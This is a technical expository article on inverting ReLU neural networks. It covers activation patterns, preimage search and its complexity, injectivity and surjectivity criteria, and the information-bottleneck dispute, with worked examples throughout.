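# Inverting deep ReLU networks and searching for inputs that produce a chosen output

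## What it means to invert a network

A neural network is a function computed in layers. Its input is a list of numbers, such as the pixel values of an image or the readings of a sensor. Each layer turns the list it receives into a new list, and the last layer produces the output. Computing the output for a given input takes little more than one matrix multiplication per layer. Inverting the network means finding the inputs that produce a given output, or any output that meets a given condition. For example, an engineer checking an aircraft controller may need to know whether any sensor reading triggers a dangerous command.

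Much of the theory concerns ReLU networks. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, is the function ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which keeps positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A ReLU layer multiplies its input x by a matrix W, adds a vector b (the bias) and applies the ReLU to every entry, so it computes ReLU(Wx + b). Each entry of this output is called a neuron. A ReLU network chains such layers, and the last one usually omits the ReLU so that outputs can be negative. The layers before the last are called hidden layers.

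A ReLU network often has no inverse. The ReLU maps both −1 and −7 to 0, and a classifier that turns thousands of pixels into ten scores must give some different images identical scores. A function is injective if no two inputs give the same output, and surjective if every possible output comes from at least one input. A function with both properties has an inverse. Even when a function has no inverse, we can look for the preimage of an output, which is the set of all inputs that the function maps to it. Under the ReLU, the preimage of 0 is the set of all numbers less than or equal to 0, and the preimage of −3 is empty. The preimage of a set of outputs is the set of all inputs whose outputs are in it.

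Inversion is easier because each neuron is either on, with a positive value, or off, with the value zero, for any given input. The input's activation pattern is the list of which neurons are on and which are off. When the pattern is fixed, every ReLU just multiplies by 1 or 0, so the layers together compute a single affine function, given by one matrix and one constant vector. The inputs that share a pattern form a linear region, which is described by one linear inequality per neuron. The value before the ReLU must be positive if the neuron is on, and zero or less if it is off.

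*The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman, 2025) describes a network with two inputs, x and y, and two hidden layers of three neurons each. When the first two neurons of each layer are on and the third is off, the inequalities reduce to y > x > 0, and the output on that region is −x. The inputs (1, 2), (1, 5) and (1, 1000) therefore all give −1, as does every other input on the ray x = 1, y > 1.

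Stargalla and colleagues found six non-equivalent definitions of "linear region" in the literature. Depending on the definition, this same small network has between three and seven regions. Defining regions by activation pattern gives seven, and this definition suits inversion best because the pattern is what a solver has to find. However, neighbouring regions can then have the same affine function. Rolnick and Körding (2019) point out in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* that this happens when some inputs switch off an entire layer.

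### Three tasks under one name

Recovery starts from a complete output, or from all the activations of one layer, and looks for the input that produced it. Lei, Jalal and colleagues (2019), in *Inverting Deep Generative models, One layer at a time*, study this task for generative networks, which turn a short code into a long output such as an image. The aim is to find the code from the image. An answer exists, though it may not be the only one. A complete layer of activations also shows which neurons of that layer were on. The difficulty is that the on/off states of the layers between the input and the observed layer, which Lei and colleagues call "ReLU configurations", are unknown.

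In targeted input search, the condition usually concerns only part of the output, for instance that one class should score higher than all others. Any allowed input that meets the condition is a solution, and there may be none. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks*, treat the task as a yes-or-no problem called REACH, which is to decide whether a given network has an input that satisfies one list of linear inequalities and produces an output that satisfies another. Sometimes people hope the answer is no. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, examined prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. They proved, among other things, that no input with an intruder sufficiently close and on a collision course produces the advice "clear of conflict".

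The most demanding task is to describe the whole preimage. In *The inverse problem for neural networks*, Forets and Schilling (2023) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to approximate the parabola x²/20, using 100 sample points between −20 and 20. They then computed which inputs give an output between 100 and 105, far above anything in the training data. For the true parabola, these inputs form two symmetric intervals, from 44.72 to 45.83 and its mirror image on the negative side. For the network, the intervals were −80.88 to −77.35 and 68.46 to 71.48, so there was still one on each side of zero, but both were in the wrong place and they were not symmetric. The same method showed that the preimage of all outputs of zero or less is empty, which proves that this network never produces a negative number, something sampling could not prove.

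Two related activities go by similar names. In the slides for their talk, Forets and Schilling use "pseudo preimage" for techniques that highlight the influential pixels of a picture or compute one image to which a classifier responds with high confidence. These techniques find at most one member of the preimage. Rolnick and Körding reconstruct a hidden network's weights by querying it, which reveals the function but does not invert it.

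### A folded line, worked by hand

A function of one variable is enough to show how the tasks come apart. Take

g(x) = 2 ReLU(x) − 4 ReLU(x − 1/2), for x between 0 and 1.

For x up to 1/2, the second ReLU is off and g(x) = 2x. Above 1/2 it is on, and g(x) = 2x − 4(x − 1/2) = 2 − 2x. The graph rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0, so g stretches the unit interval to twice its length and folds it in the middle. The function comes from *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks* (Telgarsky, 2015), which applies one more ReLU to its output, changing nothing between 0 and 1. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (2026) adds a third term, also zero on this interval, and builds an approximation of x² from repeated copies of the function. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues, 2014) describes the hidden layers of deep networks in general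 as folding the input space in this way, laying many parts of it on top of one another.

Applying g three times in a row produces a ReLU network with three hidden layers of two neurons each. Which inputs give the output 0.5?

If g(x) = y, then x is either y/2, on the rising side of g, or 1 − y/2, on the falling side. So 1/2 leads back to 1/4 and 3/4. Another step back takes 1/4 to 1/8 and 7/8, and 3/4 to 3/8 and 5/8. The last step gives eight inputs, the odd sixteenths between 0 and 1. The first neuron of each layer is on for all eight, so their activation patterns differ only in the second neurons.

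| Input | After one g | After two | After three | Second neuron in layers 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/16 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/2 | off, off, off |
| 3/16 | 3/8 | 3/4 | 1/2 | off, off, on |
| 5/16 | 5/8 | 3/4 | 1/2 | off, on, on |
| 7/16 | 7/8 | 1/4 | 1/2 | off, on, off |
| 9/16 | 7/8 | 1/4 | 1/2 | on, on, off |
| 11/16 | 5/8 | 3/4 | 1/2 | on, on, on |
| 13/16 | 3/8 | 3/4 | 1/2 | on, off, on |
| 15/16 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/2 | on, off, off |

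There is one solution per activation pattern. (Three further patterns occur only at the single points 0, 1/2 and 1, where some layer receives exactly zero.)

Recovery is impossible for this network. If somebody feeds in 5/16 and reports only the output 0.5, the input could have been any of the eight that produce 0.5. Targeted search is easy, since halving 0.5 three times gives one such input, 1/16. Describing the whole preimage means listing all eight numbers, and the list doubles with every further layer. *Benefits of depth in neural networks* (2016) shows that k applications of such a single-peaked function produce 2^(k−1) peaks. The graph crosses the height 0.5 twice per peak, so there are 2^k solutions. With fifty layers, or 100 neurons, the preimage of 0.5 has more than a quadrillion members, but finding one of them still takes only fifty halvings.

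### Why a search always ends, and why that is little comfort

The folded line could be inverted one step at a time. A cruder method, which needs no insight into the network, works for general networks by checking activation patterns one by one. Under a fixed pattern, the network is one affine function, so a condition such as "output equal to 0.5" becomes a linear equation in the input, and the pattern itself adds one linear inequality per neuron. If the restrictions on allowed inputs are also linear, finding a suitable input with that pattern is a linear program, which computers can solve in polynomial time (the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size). Solving it either finds an input that works or shows that the pattern contains none, in which case the method moves on to the next pattern.

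For the pattern off, on, on in the example, the three layers reduce to 8x − 2. The inequalities require x to lie between 1/4 and 3/8. Setting 8x − 2 = 1/2 gives x = 5/16, which is in that range, so the pattern passes the test.

Each neuron is either on or off, so a network with N neurons has at most 2^N activation patterns. The search is therefore finite, and it ends with either an input that meets the condition or a proof that no such input exists. Every ReLU network is "invertible in principle" in this weakest sense, whether or not it is injective.

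Checking every activation pattern can take far too long. One hundred neurons allow up to 2^100 patterns, about 1.3 × 10^30, and a machine that tested a billion of them every second would need about forty trillion years. The ACAS Xu networks have 300 ReLUs each. Katz and colleagues report that when a solver simply splits each ReLU into its two cases, the exponential growth occurs in practice as well as in theory, so the approach works only for very small networks. *An Analytical Approach to Compute the Exact Preimage of Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (2022) reaches the same conclusion about its own exact method for computing the whole preimage.

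2^100 is an upper bound, and many networks have far fewer regions. With two inputs, a single layer of 100 neurons has at most 5,051 linear regions by the formula that Montúfar and colleagues quote, because 100 straight lines can cut a plane into at most that many pieces. With 100 inputs, the same layer can reach 2^100. *Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2020) reports that in experiments on trained networks, the number of regions typically grows as a polynomial in the number of ReLUs, with the input dimension as its degree. This growth is manageable for a controller with five inputs, but for a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels the degree would be 784, which again makes listing every region infeasible.

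Complexity theory addresses whether a cleverer method could avoid the enumeration. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. NP contains those in which every "yes" answer has a certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time, however long it takes to find. In coNP, every "no" answer has such a certificate. Deciding whether a ReLU layer is injective is in coNP, because two different inputs with the same output prove that it is not. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves that this problem is among the hardest in coNP. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-hard problem, and the common belief is that none exists.

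Targeted search is in NP. Katz and colleagues argued that a solution can be checked by running the network forwards on the input and looking at the output. Sälzer and Lange found a gap in this argument. An input is a list of real numbers, and nothing had ruled out that every solution needs far more digits than a checker could read in polynomial time. They instead used the activation pattern as the certificate, which takes one bit per neuron and can be checked with a single linear program. The original argument is also sound, because if a linear program with rational coefficients has an optimal solution, it has one short enough to read in polynomial time.

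Sälzer and Lange conclude from the same reasoning that REACH can be solved in polynomial time if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed bound, no matter how many inputs the network has or how long the lists of conditions are. Without such a bound the problem is NP-complete, and the difficulty comes from choosing whether each neuron is on or off.

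## When each output has at most one input, or at least one

We don't have to guess the neurons' on/off states when the output determines them. The Leaky ReLU is a variant of the ReLU that multiplies negative values by a small positive slope instead of replacing them with zero. With slope 0.1, it maps −7 to −0.7 and −1 to −0.1. Different inputs always give different outputs, and each output has the same sign as its input, so we can undo the function by keeping positive values and dividing negative ones by 0.1.

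Consider a layer that computes y = LeakyReLU(Wx + b), where W is a square, invertible matrix. Its inverse is

x = W⁻¹(LeakyReLU⁻¹(y) − b).

Every y has exactly one such x, so the layer is a bijection (both injective and surjective). A network made of these layers is a bijection too, and we invert it by working back from the last layer to the first, solving one system of linear equations per layer. For example, if a layer has no bias and its matrix has rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), the input (1, 3) gives the products 4 and −2, which the Leaky ReLU turns into (4, −0.2). To invert the layer, we turn −0.2 back into −2 and then find the only two numbers with sum 4 and difference −2, which are 1 and 3.

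Inverting the network this way loses precision. Dividing a negative output by 0.1 magnifies any error in it tenfold, and over ten layers the factor can reach ten billion, without counting the effect of the matrices. Maillard, Bandeira and colleagues (2024), in *Injectivity of ReLU networks*, remark that with the Leaky ReLU, the question of injectivity reduces to whether the matrices are injective, and that the sensitivity of the inverse may then be more interesting to study.

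An ordinary ReLU network can compute the same bijection, because LeakyReLU(t) = ReLU(t) − 0.1 ReLU(−t). Two ReLU neurons replace each leaky one, and the next layer's matrix does the subtraction. Some ReLU networks are therefore exactly reversible, but their hidden layers have more neurons than the network has inputs. A single ReLU layer with a square, invertible matrix is never injective, because some inputs make every entry of Wx + b negative, and the layer maps all those inputs to zero.

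### The spanning criterion

Puthawala and colleagues found the exact condition for a ReLU layer to be injective, and *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* (Froese, Grillo and Skutella, 2024) starts from it. A layer with weight matrix W and no bias is injective exactly when, for every input z, the rows of W whose product with z is zero or more span the input space. The products of an unknown input with these rows are then enough to determine that input.

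To prove this, suppose that for some z the collected rows do not span the input space. Then there is a direction v perpendicular to all of them. A small enough step from z along v leaves the products with the collected rows unchanged and keeps the products with the other rows negative. The output therefore stays the same, so the layer is not injective.

For the converse, suppose that two different inputs x and y give the same output, and let z be their midpoint. If a neuron is on for x, it has the same positive value for y, so its row is perpendicular to x − y. If a neuron is off for both, the product of its row with z is negative, unless the row's products with x and y are both zero, in which case the row is again perpendicular to x − y. Every row whose product with z is zero or more is therefore perpendicular to x − y, so these rows cannot span the space.

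The criterion requires an injective layer with n inputs to have at least 2n neurons, an expansion ratio (outputs divided by inputs) of 2. A neuron that is on for z is off for −z, so if we choose z to avoid products of exactly zero, the rows collected at z and those collected at −z don't overlap. Each group needs at least n rows to span a space of n dimensions. With suitable weights, 2n neurons are enough. *The Injectivity Threshold of a Gaussian ReLU Layer* (Xie, 2026) gives the standard example, the map from x to (ReLU(x), ReLU(−x)). This map sends (3, −5) to (3, 0, 0, 5), and subtracting the second half from the first returns (3, −5).

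The same proof works with a bias if we collect the rows for which the product plus the bias is zero or more. Adding a bias can make an injective layer non-injective. For example, (ReLU(x), ReLU(−x)) is injective, but (ReLU(x − 1), ReLU(−x − 1)) maps every x between −1 and 1 to (0, 0). If a layer isn't injective without a bias, adding one can't make it injective over the whole input space, because far enough from the origin the products outweigh any fixed bias.

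### How wide a random layer has to be

The layer with 2n neurons works because its rows come in opposite pairs. Networks usually start training from random weights, which are not paired this way. Suppose the weights are independent draws from a normal distribution and there is no bias.

For any one input, each neuron is active with probability 1/2, so about m/2 of a layer's m neurons are active. Any n rows of a random matrix are linearly independent with probability one, so by the spanning criterion the layer is injective if at least n neurons are active in every direction. An expansion ratio slightly above 2 achieves this in a typical direction, but injectivity depends on the worst direction, which we can choose after seeing the weights. Xie writes H(u) for the number of active neurons in direction u and shows that, with probability one, the layer is injective exactly when the minimum of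 H(u) over all directions is at least n.

Maillard and colleagues use Cover's theorem, a classical result about separating points with a plane, to derive a first bound on how few neurons the worst direction leaves on. If a large random layer has an expansion ratio below 2, there is almost certainly a direction that switches off every neuron. If the ratio is below 3, we can pick almost 2n of the neurons and find a direction that switches all of them off. That leaves fewer than n neurons that could be on, so a ratio below 3 is not enough for each output to have at most one input.

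Puthawala and colleagues raised this lower bound to about 3.4 and proved that a ratio of 10.5 is enough. Later work by Paleka and by Clum lowered the sufficient ratio to 9.091. Together with Bandeira and Mixon, they conjectured a sharp threshold near 8.34. They started from a geometric restatement of the problem, in which injectivity fails if a random subspace meets a certain union of cones. Instead of asking whether the two meet, they used the average Euler characteristic of their intersection, which is easier to compute because it adds up over the pieces of a shape.

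Bandeira was later among those who refuted the conjecture. Maillard and colleagues noticed that the number of active neurons is the energy of the spherical perceptron, a model from statistical physics in which the energy of a unit vector is the number of random inequalities it violates. The worst direction for injectivity is the state of lowest energy. Using a method that physicists trust but cannot fully justify, they predicted a threshold near 6.698. They also proved that a ratio of about 7.65 is enough, which rules out 8.34.

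Xie's preprint of October 2026 supplies a proof that a sharp threshold exists. If the expansion ratio stays at a fixed value below the threshold while the dimensions grow, the probability that the layer is injective tends to zero. Above the threshold it tends to one. The proof replaces the minimum of H(u) by a soft minimum,

−(1/β) log(average over all directions u of exp(−β H(u))),

in which a larger β gives more weight to directions with few active neurons. Xie proves the formula that Maillard and colleagues had conjectured for the limit of this quantity, and then shows that nearly worst directions occupy enough of the sphere for the soft minimum to approach the true one. The threshold is the ratio at which the worst direction has exactly one active neuron per input, in the limit.

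The threshold's exact value is less certain than its existence. Xie proves that it is at least 4 and below 7, using exact arithmetic for the upper bound. Evaluating the formula numerically gives about 6.698, which agrees with the earlier prediction but has no guaranteed error bound. Stojnic, whose method also comes from the theory of random processes, obtained 6.7157 and then 6.7004 at successive levels of refinement, under assumptions that Xie regards as unproved. Nobody knows what happens exactly at the threshold, and others still need to check the proof because it is long and new.

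If the value near 6.698 is right, then at the threshold a typical direction has about 3.35n active neurons and the worst direction has only n. In large random layers, this minimum count varies little relative to the layer's size. Replacing one row changes the minimum by at most one, and Xie uses this to bound its fluctuations. With 10,000 inputs and 70,000 neurons, the probability that the minimum differs from its average by 1,000 or more is below one in a trillion.

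For a greyscale image of 784 pixels, the paired construction needs 1,568 neurons, while a random layer needs roughly 5,250. Maillard and colleagues expect some of their results to hold for other distributions of independent weights. Training makes the weights depend on the data and on one another, so the threshold describes a network before training. A trained layer may do better or worse, and we have to examine its weights to find out.

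### Deep networks and limited inputs

If every layer of a network is injective, so is the network. If each layer had to double the number of values, 100 inputs would grow to 102,400 values after ten layers. But Puthawala and colleagues showed that it is enough for the number to double from the network's input to its output, because random linear maps can reduce it again between layers.

This follows from counting dimensions. If the network has n inputs, the outputs of any layer form a surface of at most n dimensions, however many neurons the layer has. A linear map merges two points of this surface only if it maps their difference to zero. The differences between distinct points fill at most 2n dimensions, and a random linear map to 2n + 1 numbers almost surely maps none of them to zero. A ReLU layer can therefore expand 2n + 1 numbers to 4n + 2, and a random matrix can bring them back to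 2n + 1 without merging any two inputs, so the width no longer grows with depth. Puthawala and colleagues also proved that injective ReLU networks can approximate any continuous function if the output has enough dimensions, so requiring injectivity makes a network wider but does little to limit what it can compute.

A deep network can also be injective when some of its layers are not. As Froese and colleagues point out, a later layer only has to map different values to different outputs when the earlier layers can produce those values. Suppose that a layer computing (ReLU(x), ReLU(−x)) feeds a second ReLU layer with the identity matrix and no bias. The second layer is not injective on the whole space, because it replaces every negative number with zero. But the first layer outputs only non-negative numbers, which the second layer leaves unchanged.

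Real inputs are limited too, since pixel values lie in a fixed range and engineers usually normalise other data before feeding it to a network. In *Convex Geometry of ReLU-Layers, Injectivity on the Ball and Local Reconstruction*, Haider, Ehler and Balazs (2023) study when a layer is injective on a ball of a given radius around the origin. The midpoint proof still works, because the midpoint of two inputs in the ball is also in the ball. A positive bias now helps, because it can keep a neuron on even where its product is negative. If the rows have length one, a bias equal to the radius keeps every neuron on throughout the ball, so the layer is affine there.

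Often a smaller bias is enough. Haider and colleagues give the example of the Mercedes-Benz frame, three unit vectors in the plane at angles of 120 degrees. A layer with these rows has an expansion ratio of 1.5, so it cannot be injective on the whole plane, but a bias of 1/2 makes it injective on the disc of radius 1. The three vectors sum to zero, so their products with any input do too. If two products were below −1/2, the third would exceed 1, which is impossible on the disc. At least two neurons are therefore always on or exactly at zero, and any two of the vectors span the plane. Doubling the radius doubles the bias that this argument requires. With four vectors pointing to the corners of a regular tetrahedron, the corresponding bias on the unit ball is 1/√3 (about 0.577).

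For less regular rows, Haider and colleagues treat the row vectors as the corners of a convex solid. If the origin lies inside the solid, the cones from the origin through its faces cover the entire space, and the corners of each face span the space. The layer is then injective if its biases keep the neurons of each face active throughout that face's cone. The method gives a bias for each neuron, and together these biases guarantee injectivity on the ball. The condition is only sufficient, so a layer that fails it may still be injective.

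### Checking a given network

Froese and colleagues use directed graphs, which consist of nodes joined by arrows, to prove that deciding injectivity is among the hardest problems in coNP. The input assigns a number to every node except one, whose number is always 0. For each arrow, the layer has one neuron that outputs the drop in value from the arrow's start to its end, or zero if the value rises.

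An arrow that runs downhill is on, and its output is the difference between its two nodes. If the downhill arrows connect every node to the one fixed at 0, we can work out the whole input from these differences. If they leave a group of nodes disconnected, we can shift all the numbers in that group by the same small amount without changing the output. The uphill arrows can never form a loop. So the layer fails to be injective exactly when we can remove a loop-free set of arrows and leave the graph in separate parts (ignoring the directions of the remaining arrows). Froese and colleagues prove that deciding whether such a set exists is NP-hard, even though each neuron in these layers has at most two non-zero weights.

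The problem is manageable when there are few inputs. Froese and colleagues give an algorithm for a layer with d inputs whose running time is (d + 1)^d times a polynomial in the size of the layer. It looks for a direction in which the active rows fail to span the input space, and it builds a list of neurons assumed to be on. At each stage, if some direction consistent with the list switches off every neuron whose row would add a dimension to the span, the algorithm has found a failure of injectivity. Otherwise, every remaining direction switches on at least one of those neurons, and Helly's theorem implies that d + 1 of them are enough to cover all these directions. The algorithm tries adding each of the d + 1 to the list in turn. Every choice adds a dimension to the span, so no branch makes more than d choices.

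For five inputs this gives 6^5 = 7,776 branches, however many neurons the layer has. The obvious method, which goes through every region of the layer, has a bound on the order of m^d for m neurons and d inputs, or about 2.4 trillion for 300 neurons and five inputs. The new bound rises to about 26 billion with ten inputs and is useless for images. A much better algorithm is unlikely, because under the exponential time hypothesis, a common assumption about how much time computers need to solve logical formulas, no algorithm can decide injectivity in time that grows less than exponentially in m + d.

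These results concern one layer over the whole input space. Somebody who has trained a network may only want to know whether it gives the same output for different inputs near a particular point. Cui, Bertalan and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Invertibility in Neural Networks via Mixed-Integer Programming*, define two radii around such a point. The first is the largest radius within which no two inputs share an output. The second is the largest radius within which no other input shares the output of the point itself, and it is at least as large as the first. For example, the folded line g from the last section rises until 1/2 and then falls, and g(0.3) = 0.6. The first radius around 0.3 is 0.2, because any larger interval crosses the fold and contains inputs that share outputs. The second radius is 0.4, because the other input with output 0.6 is 0.7.

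To test a given radius, Cui and colleagues use two copies of the network and maximise the distance between their inputs, requiring both inputs to lie in the ball and both outputs to be equal. They write this as a mixed-integer program, with a 0-or-1 variable for each neuron's on/off state. If the maximum distance is zero, the network is injective on the ball. Otherwise, the solver returns two different inputs with the same output. Repeating the test with larger and smaller radii narrows down the largest radius at which the network is injective on the ball.

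They tried this on a random network with one input, two hidden layers of ten neurons and one output. The largest radii within which no two inputs shared an output were 0.157 around −1.8, 0.322 around −1 and 0.214 around −0.3. The nearest other input with the same output as −1 was 0.553 away. So a network that is not injective can still have a guaranteed inverse on a small interval, whose size varies from point to point.

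Cui and colleagues study networks that predict how a physical system evolves. The equations of such a system often allow only one past for each present state, but an approximation in discrete time steps may allow several. For the Brusselator, a model of an oscillating chemical reaction, finding the state before a simple forward time step means solving a cubic equation. In one of their examples, every state on the repeating cycle has three possible predecessors, only one of them on the cycle. Smaller time steps move the folds further from the states of interest, both in the step-by-step calculation and in a network trained to imitate it.

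### Reaching every output

An injective network may still have no input that produces the output we want. A ReLU layer cannot produce an output with a negative entry, and a network whose final layer has no ReLU may still be unable to produce some outputs.

Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, study networks with as many outputs as inputs. They call an architecture "almost always surjective" if, for all weights except a set of zero volume, the network can produce all outputs except a set of zero volume. Ordinary ReLU networks with one hidden layer wider than the input fail this condition. If all the weights from the hidden layer to the first output are positive, that output cannot fall below its bias, because every hidden neuron outputs zero or more. The set of weights with this property has positive volume.

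Some such ReLU networks still reach every output. The function ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x, so it reaches every number, and it still does after small changes to its weights. The failure in the proof is also rare in wide networks. With 100 hidden neurons and random weight signs, the chance that all the weights to a given output are positive is 1 in 2^100. Other weights may fail for other reasons, but the theorem does not show how common failures are.

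The Leaky ReLU does not settle the matter either. An early version of the paper included a theorem that Leaky ReLU networks are almost always surjective even when their hidden layers are wider than the input. A small example contradicts it. With slope 0.1, the function

LeakyReLU(x) + 0.5 LeakyReLU(−x)

equals 0.95x for positive x and −0.4x for negative x, so it is never negative. Small changes to the weights or biases still leave the outputs with a lower limit, so the exceptions have positive volume. The latest version no longer lists the theorem among its results. Square, invertible matrices are essential to the bijection at the start of this section, and once the hidden layers widen, a Leaky ReLU network can lose both injectivity and surjectivity.

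A network with a single output is surjective if its output takes every real value. Because the output changes continuously with the input, this happens exactly when the output has neither an upper nor a lower limit. Froese and colleagues prove that deciding whether such a network is surjective is NP-hard, even with one hidden layer.

One common design guarantees surjectivity whatever the weights. Many modern networks consist of blocks of the form

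g(x) = f(LN(x)) + x,

where f is a smaller network, such as a ReLU network. LN stands for layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of the entries, divides by their standard deviation, and then rescales and shifts the result with trained parameters. Engineers call this pre-normalisation because it comes before f. Adding x at the end is a residual connection. Jiang and Haghtalab prove that g is surjective for every continuous f, provided that x and f(LN(x)) have the same number of entries.

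Suppose that we want the output y. We need an x with f(LN(x)) + x = y, or equivalently

x = y − f(LN(x)).

We call the right-hand side F(x) and look for a fixed point of F, an x that F maps to itself. Normalisation keeps LN(x) within a ball of fixed size, however large x is. Because f is continuous, the length of f(LN(x)) never exceeds some number M, so the length of F(x) never exceeds the length of y plus M. F therefore maps any ball around the origin with a radius larger than this sum into itself. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, every continuous function from a ball to itself has a fixed point, so F has one, and it is an input with the output y.

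The proof depends on a small constant that programmers add to the denominator when they implement normalisation. Without it, the formula divides by zero when all entries of x are equal, because their standard deviation is zero. Jiang and Haghtalab leave the constant out for simplicity and say that this does not affect their proofs, but LN then jumps at these points and Brouwer's theorem no longer applies. Suppose x has two entries, f returns its argument unchanged, and LN has no constant and no trained rescaling. Then LN(x) is (1, −1) whenever the first entry is larger and (−1, 1) whenever the second is larger. The block adds 2 to any positive difference between the entries and subtracts 2 from any negative one, so it can never produce two entries that differ by less than 2.

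With the constant, the block also reaches these outputs, but only from a thin strip of inputs. If we add 0.00001 to the variance before taking the square root, every output whose entries differ by less than 2 comes from an input whose entries differ by less than 0.035. An output difference of 1 requires an input difference of about 0.0036.

The same example shows that the proof does not lead to a search method. Applying F repeatedly, which is a natural way to search, can fail to reach the fixed point. Let the target be an output whose first entry exceeds its second by 1, and start from two equal entries. The differences between the entries are 0, 1, −1 and 3 (to within a fraction of a thousandth), and then keep alternating between −1 and 3. They never approach 0.0036. Brouwer's theorem guarantees that a fixed point exists in the ball, but it gives neither a direction to move in nor a limit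 on how long a search will take. Jiang and Haghtalab stress that surjectivity does not ensure that anyone can find the input with a feasible amount of computation.

Surjectivity also doesn't make the input unique. If f reverses the sign of its argument instead, the block subtracts 2 from large positive differences and adds 2 to large negative ones. An output with two equal entries then comes from three inputs with the same mean, whose differences are 0, about 2 and about −2.

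## How a network can compress its input without erasing it

A reversible network can still squeeze different inputs very close together. If a layer multiplies its input by 0.000001, the inputs 0 and 1 become 0 and 0.000001, and multiplying by a million recovers the originals exactly. But if we round the outputs to three decimal places, both become 0.000. Rounding inside a computer can have the same effect. If the layer also adds 100, the outputs should be 100 and 100.000001, but standard 32-bit numbers near 100 come in steps of about 0.0000076, so the computer stores both as 100.

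Compression in this geometric sense moves inputs closer together. In exact arithmetic, the inputs can still be recovered unless the network erases the differences between them by giving them exactly the same output. This distinction between compression and erasure was central to a long dispute about what training does to networks.

### The information-bottleneck dispute

The dispute concerns mutual information, which measures how much a layer's activations T reveal about the input X:

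I(X;T) = H(X) − H(X|T).

H(X) is the entropy of the input, roughly the number of yes-or-no questions (bits) needed to identify it. H(X|T) is the number still needed once T is known. With 4,096 equally likely inputs, the entropy is 12 bits. A layer that gives each input its own activations retains all 12 bits, while one that merges them in pairs retains 11.

According to the information-bottleneck theory of deep learning, a good layer keeps the information needed to predict the label and discards the rest. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, looked for this in small networks that sorted 4,096 inputs into two classes. The neurons used tanh, an S-shaped function with values between −1 and 1. To compute the mutual information, they divided this range into 30 equal bins and recorded only each activation's bin. Early in training, the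 layers gained information about the labels. During the much longer second phase, their measured information about the input fell. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed this fall to the randomness of stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights using small random batches of data, and believed it was largely responsible for the absence of overfitting.

Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018) point out in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* that the layers of these networks don't merge inputs, so the information can't really have fallen. Tanh is strictly increasing, so a tanh layer gives distinct inputs distinct activations for all weights except a set of zero volume. The true mutual information is therefore 12 bits throughout training. When Goldfeld and colleagues repeated the measurement with smaller and smaller bins, the curves approached this value.

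For inputs that vary continuously, the true mutual information between the input and a layer's output is usually infinite. If x can be any number between 0 and 1 and a layer outputs 0.000001x, every binary digit of x can be recovered from the exact output, and each digit adds one bit.

A network's output can have infinite mutual information with its input even if the network is not reversible. If x follows a normal distribution, ReLU(x) has infinite mutual information with x because it preserves positive inputs exactly, yet it maps all negative inputs to zero. The same is true of a layer that copies one of two such inputs and drops the other: its output has infinite mutual information with its input, but the dropped value cannot be recovered.

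The argument about distinct inputs does not fully cover ReLU networks either. If all the inputs are positive, a neuron with a negative weight and no bias maps them all to zero, and still does so if the weight changes slightly. *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?* (2023) proves that, for any given ReLU network, a layer's information about the input beyond what the label provides is finite for infinitely many continuous input distributions. So a ReLU network can lose information in the strict sense, but the binned measurements do not show whether it has.

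### What the measurements were tracking

*On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (Saxe, Bansal and colleagues, 2019) explains the measured fall with a single neuron that multiplies a normally distributed input by a weight and applies tanh. When the weight is small, all outputs are near zero and occupy few bins. A larger weight spreads them over more bins, so the measured information rises. A very large weight pushes almost every output close to −1 or 1, into the two outermost bins, and the measured information drops to about one bit, even though the exact outputs are still all different. Weights tend to grow during training, so the measured information rises and then falls.

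A ReLU neuron's output has no upper limit, so a larger weight keeps spreading its positive outputs over more bins. Saxe and colleagues trained ReLU versions of the same networks, using 100 bins that covered the full range of activations, and saw no compression phase. They also found that tanh networks compressed about as much when trained on the full data set at every step as when trained on random batches, which rules out random batches as the main cause of compression.

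The compression measured in ReLU networks depends on the choice of bins. *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) used bins that adapt to the distribution of activations, and found that fixed bins consistently underestimate compression in a ReLU network. Goldfeld and colleagues also gave a counterexample to the claim that compression requires an activation function that levels off at both ends. They trained a two-neuron Leaky ReLU network on the numbers 1 to 8, with one label for the first four and another for the rest. With a little noise added to each neuron, the mutual information fell when activations with the same label moved closer together.

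The noise makes the mutual information finite. Two activations are distinguishable only if they are far apart compared with the noise, so the mutual information roughly measures how many distinct clusters remain. In the noisy networks that Goldfeld and colleagues trained, it rose when the activations spread out and fell when inputs of the same class clustered. Binning measures the same clustering. Geiger (2020) reviewed the literature in *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* and concluded that the compression in information-plane plots is often compatible with activations shrinking or clustering, and that a real loss of information can often be ruled out.

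Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby anticipated part of the objection. They note that mutual information does not reflect the complexity of a deterministic function, and propose adding a small amount of noise to fix this. Saxe and colleagues reply that the networks contain no such noise during training or use, so its size is arbitrary, and two networks that compute the same function can get different mutual information values. Adding noise is a reasonable way to measure how well a layer's activations would tolerate imprecise storage, but it cannot show whether the layer is reversible.

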